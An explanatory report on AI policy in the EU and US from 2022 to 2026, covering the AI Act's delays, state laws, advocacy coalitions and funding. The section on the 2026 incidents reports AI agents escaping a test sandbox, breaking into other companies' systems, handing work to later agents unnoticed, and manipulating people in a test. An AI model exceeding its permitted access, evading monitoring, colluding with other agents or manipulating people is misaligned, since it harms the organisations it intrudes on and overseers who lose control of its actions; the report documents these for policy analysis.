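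### The Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems also needed technical standards detailing how companies could meet their duties. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify the EU's technology laws. It explained, in a document published by the Council of the European Union, that consultations with companies and other interested parties had revealed problems with applying the Act.

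The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this and set fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. They took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would otherwise have started.

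*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the AI Act's duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The delay will have effects long after it ends, because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The extra sixteen months therefore allow more products onto the market that may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a welfare office could use a fraud-scoring system bought in 2027 for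 almost three years before that deadline.

Other changes were smaller. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had exempted through the filter. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, but companies no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons for the exemption, which is the part a campaign group would most want to read. A regulator can still ask for the full assessment. Equality bodies now request documents about a system through the market regulator, but they keep any powers under other laws to go to the company directly.

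One amendment could help detect discrimination. It lets companies and public bodies, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as people's ethnicity to look for bias in any AI system. Previously, the Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do this. Checking whether a benefits score treats ethnic minorities fairly requires knowing who belongs to one. But the Act does not require these extra checks, and the data could do harm if it leaked. The change therefore creates a conflict between equality and privacy, both of which digital-rights groups want to protect.

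Supporters of deregulation were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only gained time. This is broadly right about the high-risk duties, most of which are still in the law. Companies that wanted them abolished and groups that want them to start on time both have to campaign again before December 2027.

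### A ninth ban

The law that postponed these protections also added a ban to Article 5 on "nudifier" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI that produces child abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Public anger had grown the previous winter, when X users got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs.

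The ban covers apps designed for this purpose, but a provider also breaks the law if its system can predictably produce such images without much technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. A warning in the instructions is not enough. The October 2022 letter had similarly asked for the company that builds a system to be responsible for it, whereas the Council had planned to let developers avoid duties by excluding high-risk uses. But the ban applies to only one kind of harm. Politicians of every party found its victims easy to support, while people whom a border agency's software wrongly marks as security risks have fewer allies.

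### Whose gains lasted

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect a year later. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that wider enforcement began at the same time. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

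Developers must now assess loss of control, while employers need not yet check their hiring tools under the Act. This looks like a victory for existential-risk groups over digital-rights groups, but industry had not planned that result. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules, and they got a delay only for the set that covers hiring tools.

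The bans that digital-rights groups wanted also survived, and most had applied since February 2025. Rules for AI in medical devices and other products, which neither kind of group had prioritized, now start last. This pattern fits a practical explanation better than a contest between framings. The bans needed no technical standards, and the largest developers had the Code of Practice to follow. The high-risk duties affected thousands of companies, and the standards for those duties were not ready. EPRS reports that the standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management.

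Industry influence may have caused some of that delay. An anonymous participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large companies dominated the committees because few NGOs could spare the time. But writing new standards for so many kinds of system would have been slow anyway. Even so, the protections that digital-rights groups had won depended on years of technical work in which they had little part. Until that work is finished, a person with an unexplained fraud score must rely on much the same laws that the claimants against SyRI used in 2018.

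## Civil-rights and frontier-safety demands in the United States (2022–2026)

The EU's AI Act covers hiring tools and the largest AI models in a single law. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, so American campaigners have relied on presidential orders, which the next president can revoke, and on state laws, which Congress can override. Civil-rights groups and existential-risk groups began with separate demands but found a common cause in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI.

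### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022. Digital Watch's *US White House publishes Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* lists five principles: safe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated systems. These principles addressed kinds of harm that people had already challenged in court. Eric Loomis had wanted an explanation of his COMPAS score, and in Arkansas an algorithm had replaced the nurses who assessed how much care disabled people needed.

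EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), a notice from a Washington privacy group, quotes the Blueprint's call for equity assessments during design and for protection against proxies, such as a postcode that reveals someone's race. None of the Blueprint's five principles dealt with machines escaping human control. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Blueprint, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write it, signed the FAccT statement on AI's harms the following year.

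Civil-rights groups welcomed the White House's Blueprint. The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* collects reactions from the ACLU, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and EPIC. The ACLU's ReNika Moore called the principles an important step but wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs". Employers, however, could ignore the Blueprint. CHRO Association's *White House Issues “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (2022), written for heads of human resources, points out that the document was non-binding and did not count as government policy.

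### Two agendas in one executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave some of these principles more force. The White House cited the Blueprint in the order's civil-rights paragraph and promised there not to tolerate AI that harms people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". The order directed agencies to write guidance on automated decisions in public benefits, tenant screening and hiring by federal contractors, and to study risk scores in criminal justice.

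The order also covered "dual-use foundation models", very capable models that could seriously threaten security. Their developers had to report to the government on training, on who held the finished model, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, owners of very large computing clusters had to report how much computing power they had. The initial threshold for models was 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the figure the EU later chose, and no publicly known model had reached it. In *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), Covington therefore expected most AI systems to fall outside these rules.

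The rules for large models bound companies directly, whereas the civil-rights provisions mostly instructed federal agencies. This difference reflected legal authority more than priorities. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from industry for national defence, and Biden used it to impose the reporting rules for large models. No similar law let him order every landlord to test tenant-screening software for bias.

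The citation of the Blueprint shows where the civil-rights provisions came from. The reporting rules are harder to trace, because FLI's pause letter had asked for tracking of large computing centres seven months earlier, but security officials had their own reasons to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

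| Provision under Biden | Agenda | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models and computing clusters | Frontier safety | Mandatory reports ended |
| Government institute to test advanced models | Frontier safety | Renamed in June 2025; testing remained voluntary |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Mainly civil rights | Replaced in April 2025; impact assessments and appeals kept, separate duties on discrimination dropped |
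| Guidance on benefits, housing and hiring | Civil rights | Instructions ended; older equality laws still apply |

In 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order. The report describes the new order's oversight of frontier models, the most capable ones, as voluntary, with no licences or compulsory clearance before release. Neither the civil-rights agenda nor the frontier-safety agenda therefore kept its strongest provisions. The surviving rules for agencies are compulsory, so, at least on paper, a person refused a federal benefit by software may be better protected than the public is against an unsafe new model.

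### California's SB 1047

With no federal law expected soon, the existential-risk groups turned to California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers that violated the bill.

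The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

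Civil-rights groups had little at stake in SB 1047 because the bill gave people no right to complain about biased decisions. The National Organization for Women and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but the large civil-rights and civil-liberties organisations were not prominent on either side. A separate bill, AB 2930, dealt with discrimination by automated decision tools and died in August 2024 without a final vote.

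Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by cost and size and ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Google had made much the same argument in Brussels, and digital-rights groups had long insisted that a system's use matters. But those groups wanted rules for dangerous uses, and the veto created none. It also left developers free to release a model without showing that anyone had tested whether it could help with weapons, a danger that exists whatever the customer's intended use.

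A year later Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Colorado had already passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, so civil-rights and frontier-safety advocates both now had state laws they could lose.

### The fight over state laws

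In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ACLU, the Leadership Conference and FLI opposed the moratorium, along with 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

That margin exaggerates how much the campaigners achieved. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a five-year version, then abandoned it after critics complained that it would weaken protections for children and musicians. After the deal collapsed, even its main supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove the moratorium. The outcome had depended on a few undecided Republicans whose governors were telling them to protect their states' laws. Campaigners helped make the deal unpopular, but they had powerful allies.

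Congress again declined to override state AI laws that December, and Trump then tried to discourage them. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* made some federal grants conditional on states promising not to enforce AI laws that conflict with the order. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so these measures depended on the courts and on states' need for money.

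The next attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws offered federal safety rules in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that developers would face an audit every six months and describes a revolt by unions and consumer advocates. A safety group still complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Because the bill targeted state laws on model development,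 it threatened California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act more directly than Colorado's law, which concerns the use of AI in decisions about people.

Supporters of overriding state laws argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and that a federal framework is useful only if it replaces them. How much the differences between states matter depends on the rule. New York requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours and California generally within 15 days, so a developer that meets New York's deadline meets both. Rules on discrimination could be harder to reconcile, since two states might define it differently and a system's scores cannot always satisfy both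 definitions.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI had meanwhile been looking for allies well beyond the technology world. In March 2026 it announced a declaration of 33 principles, which a coalition had written in several workshops and approved in New Orleans. FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), names supporters who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The signatories include trade unions, evangelical leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen.

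*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It also calls for off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children. Its central complaint is that companies are trying to replace people at work, in friendship and in government. These concerns extend far beyond extinction, and the declaration attracted people whom the argument about extinction had not. The signatories include Jaron Lanier, who compared fear of an AI takeover to superstition in 2014; Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies over her son's death; and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

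The principles include privacy, free speech and a right to delete personal data, but none mentions discrimination or state laws. A tenant rejected by biased software could still appeal to the principles on liability and transparency. The declaration is therefore weak evidence that the dispute with Congress created this coalition, though it did bring together several groups that later defended the states.

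A letter from labour groups that spring came closer to joining the two agendas. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) warned of discrimination, surveillance and job losses. It called for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. The signatories included the Leadership Conference, CDT and TechTonic Justice, which Kevin De Liban founded after leading the Arkansas litigation. FLI added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. Signing may have required little of FLI, but it meant that an existential-risk group had endorsed a text mainly about workers' rights.

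### What happened in the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they exploited an unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) reported that the models broke in to satisfy the test's goal. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that a machine will acquire whatever helps it reach its goal, but it is weak evidence for that prediction because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack.

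The first reports described one agent, a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, but investigators later found about 1,200. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents gained control of sensitive systems at both companies and passed their work to two later generations of agents, and that nobody detected this for weeks. Some agents justified the "sacrifice" of others for the "collective", though this language does not show that they had feelings or loyalties. Their cooperation is a practical problem for a company that monitors its agents one at a time.

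Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own records and found three intrusions into other organisations' systems. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, the earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. These intrusions had a different cause, a setup mistake that had connected the models to the real internet although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth case, the company concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

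The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) also included a test, permitted by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent manipulated people to get what it needed. According to the paper, the cases had in common that nobody had specifically authorised the models' actions.

House members Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) demanded public hearings in August. Rep. Greg Casar also wrote to both companies, and his office complained that Anthropic had withheld logs and had not revealed how often models in internal use had acted outside their permitted limits. Companies may have good reasons to withhold logs that describe security flaws, but a count of such incidents would give an attacker little help.

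In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused the companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Associated Press, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed.

### The letter to Senate leaders

By then, senators were negotiating another exchange. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could also block unsafe models, but the draft would override state AI laws.

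Two days after that report, on 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. They cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and unnamed whistleblowers, probably including Coxon. They demanded binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits that include checks before deployment, and a federal minimum that states can exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The checks before deployment matter because the OpenAI and Anthropic failures happened during testing, a stage that the EU's AI Act largely excludes.

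The signatories included FLI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, but also Public Citizen, Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet. Half of the 20, counting sister organisations, had endorsed the declaration in March. All three sponsors of SB 1047 signed, as did Alex Bores, the New York politician behind the RAISE Act.

The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), EPIC, CDT and the Leadership Conference did not sign, and none of them had endorsed the declaration. Their absence does not prove that they disagreed, since the organisers may not have asked them or may have given them too little time. The ACLU and EFF also defend free speech, including the freedom to publish software, which might make them cautious about letting the government set standards for models.

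Disagreement about state laws is an unlikely explanation, at least for CDT and the Leadership Conference, because both had asked Congress for a federal floor in the workers' letter that spring. The September letter also called for a federal floor, but it described a different danger and did not mention discrimination.

| Text | Dangers emphasised | Civil-rights and digital-rights signatories |
|---|---|---|
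| EU letter, October 2022 | Bias, leaked data, manipulation | Eight of the ten signatories |
| Declaration, March 2026 | Replacement of people, loss of control, harm to children | None of the five large American groups |
| Workers' letter, spring 2026 | Discrimination, surveillance, job losses | CDT and the Leadership Conference |
| Senate letter, September 2026 | Catastrophic and possibly existential risk | Public Knowledge, but none of the five large groups |

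FLI signed all four, so it was more willing to adopt other groups' concerns than the large civil-rights groups were to adopt FLI's. That may reflect strategy as much as conviction. An organisation trying to prevent human extinction can ally with almost anyone who wants binding rules, but a civil-rights group that endorses a text about extinction may have to explain to its members why the text omits discrimination.

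### A common danger or a common opponent

The September letter shows more agreement about risk than the European one did. In 2022 FLI and the digital-rights groups avoided the subject of extinction. Four years later, consumer and democracy groups signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They could have demanded audits without making that claim. The incidents probably made it easier to accept, because a consumer group could now point to an actual break-in, though many of these groups had joined FLI's coalition before anyone had heard of a break-in.

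A common opponent better explains the civil-rights groups' cooperation with FLI. They worked on the same side against the 2025 moratorium, when they had to agree only that Congress should not cancel state laws. A group defending Colorado's rules on discrimination did not need an opinion on superintelligence. The groups in Brussels had a harder task because they wanted a new duty in an EU-wide law and had to agree on what that duty should require.

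Stopping a bill in Washington is also easier than passing one. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported on the day of the letter that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. The delay preserved the state laws, which suited every group in the coalition, but left the demand for federal audits unmet.

A stronger version of the Senate's offer would test the alliance. If Congress proposed strict federal audits of the largest models in exchange for cancelling Colorado's protections against discrimination, an existential-risk group might think the trade worthwhile, but a civil-rights group would lose a law and gain very little. The September signatories asked Congress to preserve the states' right to go further, which rules out that bargain. But they also warned against giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal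 standards", and did not say what they would do if the federal standards were stronger.

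## Money, membership and evidence behind the split

The organisations that joined these coalitions, or stayed out of them, differed in age, membership and income as well as in the risks they feared. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, by Lisa Sophie Fenner of the University of Amsterdam, examines policy and campaign documents on the EU's AI Act. Its abstract describes a split in Brussels between traditional digital-rights groups, which put fundamental rights first, and newer AI groups, which wanted protection from existential risks. Fenner attributes the split to institutional, organisational and financial factors. The abstract does not specify how each contributed or which mattered most, but other records give some idea.

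### Established campaigners and newcomers

Digital-rights groups knew the EU's institutions long before the AI Act. The EU Charter already protected privacy and equality, and every member state had a data protection authority that could receive complaints. A group that had spent years enforcing those rules could treat an unexplained fraud score as another breach of them. But no European authority was responsible for AI systems that might resist being switched off, so FLI had to ask for new duties and new assessors.

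The rights groups also had members with immediate reasons to care about the law. In a November 2021 statement, 115 organisations asked the EU to put fundamental rights first in the Act. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, the ten that drafted it included the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, and PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants. PICUM could hardly treat lie detectors at the border as less urgent than superintelligence. FLI's three employees in Brussels had no such membership, so they could work on whatever they considered most dangerous, but they could not claim to speak for people whom AI had already harmed.

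### Who paid

The largest donor on the existential-risk side is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where donations do the most good. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave an estimated $400 million to AI safety in 2025.

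The nearest European equivalent for rights groups, the European AI & Society Fund, is much smaller. It pools money from foundations and has awarded €13.6 million in grants across 27 countries since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Granted AI, a grants database, lists Ford, Open Society, Luminate and MacArthur among the Fund's supporters.

| Donor | Recipients | Amount | Period |
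|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI safety research, training and policy | $330 million | 2016 to 2023 |
| Elon Musk | Research programme run by FLI | $10 million | 2015 |
| Vitalik Buterin | FLI | About $500 million after sale | 2021 |
| European AI & Society Fund | Public-interest groups in Europe | €13.6 million | Since 2020 |
| Ten American foundations | AI work in the public interest | More than $200 million promised | Announced in 2023 |

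Over the years in the table, Open Philanthropy gave an average of about $40 million a year and the European Fund between €2 million and €3 million. These figures exaggerate the difference in campaigning power, because much of Open Philanthropy's money paid for technical research and the training of young researchers, while the Fund concentrates on policy and public accountability. Foundations such as Ford also give directly to rights groups. Even so, individual European groups had little to spend. The Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* describes a round of grants averaging about €129,000 per organisation, enough for perhaps two employees.

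Most of FLI's wealth came from an unexpected gift of cryptocurrency. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent half of their coins to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to attract publicity. Buterin passed a large share to FLI. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks political donors, values the gift at $665.8 million. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), Buterin expected that FLI could sell only a small part, but FLI raised roughly $500 million. In 2023, the year of the pause letter, FLI's other income was only $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000, so Buterin's gift probably paid for most of FLI's work that year.

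Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not fit well with the idea that rich donors bought the existential-risk framing. FLI's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional, and CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his warning that big political campaigns about AI could end in authoritarianism or a global backlash. The money gave FLI independence, even from Buterin himself. Rights groups, by contrast, had to keep applying to foundations, many of which have social-justice programmes of their own. According to the European Fund's *Annual report 2025*, more than half of its grantees are social and environmental justice organisations. Those groups held their views before the Fund existed, so its money probably helped them to work on AI rather than persuading them that discrimination mattered.

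### Paid fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

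The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay people who work in the federal government or on Capitol Hill. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is partly unfair because Open Philanthropy had publicly advertised for fellows to start in 2022. However, a voter who phoned a senator's office still could not have known who paid the adviser.

The programme had by then become a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that fellows and their host offices set the agenda, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also promised to raise money from a wide range of sources. One fellow's subject was auditing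 AI tools for equity, which is closer to the rights groups' concerns.

That last promise is hard to check from tax records. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants to Horizon totaling about $30 million. Of that, $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and about $17 million came through three large charities that pass on other people's donations and don't have to identify the original donors.

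The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Horizon's profiles mention two fellows who worked on limiting chip exports, a policy that many effective altruists favour. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the placements a conflict of interest. But some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI, and the Examiner did not show that any fellow had changed a law. Even without instruction from a donor, a senator's adviser can affect policy by choosing which experts to call, and such choices leave few records.

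A remark by Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation and a prominent figure in effective altruism, is better evidence of influence than the placements are. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and "a key executive action" expected the following week, almost certainly Biden's order on AI. Matheny had a reason to impress his own staff, but he spoke before the order came out, so he was not claiming credit after the event. It is unclear from the remark which provisions RAND had influenced.

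In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, had described the sponsors as foundations, corporations and individuals, and reported more than 130 applications. Congress lacked technical staff, and whoever paid to supply them gained access. Rights groups with grants of €129,000 could not have paid for staff on anything like this scale.

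### Cases, forecasts and tests

Digital-rights groups argue mostly from harm that has already happened. In 2024 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) advised the European Fund on how to enforce the AI Act. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) recommended paying for test cases, mapping the systems that governments use in migration and national security, and searching the EU's public register for systems that companies had wrongly exempted. It also recommended that the people most affected by AI lead the campaign.

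Individual cases of harm persuade courts because someone can check them. But they come to light late, and only through people who know that software affected them. Hardly anyone could establish that about SyRI. Individual cases also don't show how common the harm is. To measure that, campaigners need an audit with a known number of subjects, such as Gender Shades.

Existential-risk groups have to act before the event they warn about could prove them right. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction could happen only once, so nobody could learn from it, and that if it never happens, nobody can tell which grants helped. A campaign against river pollution can test the water to see whether it is working, but donors concerned with extinction have to rely on theory, forecasts and indirect signs of progress. They choose those signs according to what they already expect AI to do.

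The dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows how hard such disagreements are to settle. Some people in the movement think the grant helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous technology. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave safety advocates a say in the company. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant.

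Tests of AI models give existential-risk groups evidence that is easier to check. A tester can give a model a task and record whether it deceives its users or breaks into another computer. Johnson (2026) objects in *Measuring the Machine* that common tests treat a model as an isolated predictor and ignore the people and institutions around it. A model could pass every such test and still do harm in a welfare office that treats its guesses as facts. The objection is sound, but the tests are still useful because some dangers depend mainly on what the model can do. Since the break-ins of 2026, existential-risk groups have also been able to cite real incidents, so the two sides' evidence has become more similar.

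### What 3,555 papers have in common

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the research behind the two framings. They collected 1,775 AI ethics papers from two conferences, including FAccT, covering every year since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conference, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The collection ends in July 2025.

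The study compared the vocabulary of the two sets of papers and sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discussed. A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined ideas from both fields. Classing each score as high (3 or more) or low produced four categories. The table covers the 3,536 papers with full texts.

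| Category | Discusses the other field | Combines both fields | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's view of the problem. Safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing them in depth. Both responses were rare, and 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

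The name "disengagement" makes this silence seem more hostile than it probably was. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the term as a deliberate refusal to discuss the disagreement, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from omission in papers on narrow technical subjects where the disagreement was not relevant. The scores are also uncertain, because the researchers agreed only moderately with the model when they rated 272 of the papers themselves. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the final agreement figure is not fully independent of the model.

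The evidence for the overlaps is different, because one of the researchers sorted the papers by hand from their titles and abstracts. Researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, secret training data, deliberate misuse and weak international rules, but they often have different goals for the same work. For example, ethics researchers study explanations so that a person can challenge a decision, while safety researchers study a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. Only the ethics papers discussed facial recognition, racial disparities or the lack of a way to appeal. Self-improving systems and models that secretly cooperate appeared almost entirely in safety papers.

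The papers that brought the fields together were mostly about values and governance. None of the 59 "bridging" papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while 20 percent of the disengaged papers did. Only six papers in the three rarer categories considered whether many AI systems that are each safe alone might be dangerous together. Both sides have a reason to study this, since hiring tools that share a model can all make the same mistake, and OpenAI's agents had cooperated without anyone noticing.

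Published papers are an imperfect guide to campaign groups because much of the dispute took place on blogs and social media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not study funding, which they thought might be a main cause of the dispute.

### Cooperation without shared reasons

Researchers had proposed ways to cooperate before the quarrel of 2023. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that dividing AI's near-term and long-term problems between two camps was a mistake. They said that some existing problems would grow as AI became more capable, and that the institutions governments created for current systems would affect how they handled later ones. They wanted researchers to pay more attention to these connections.

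Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more political proposal in 2021. They argued that the two AI communities could keep their own views and work together on selected policies, before their chance to influence the law had passed. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. For example, a judge who believes in deterrence and one who believes in retribution may choose the same prison sentence.

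Reasons matter again once someone has to fill in the details, because agreement on a policy can hide a conflict about power. Suppose both sides support a law that requires a licence to train the largest models. An existential-risk group might be content if three closely supervised companies received licences, because fewer developers would mean fewer chances of disaster. A digital-rights group might object that the law had given three companies control of a technology everyone needs. In papers about whether developers should release their models openly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found much the same disagreement over how much central control is justified. They also warn that when members of a coalition avoid difficult questions, one side can use the other's concerns as cover.

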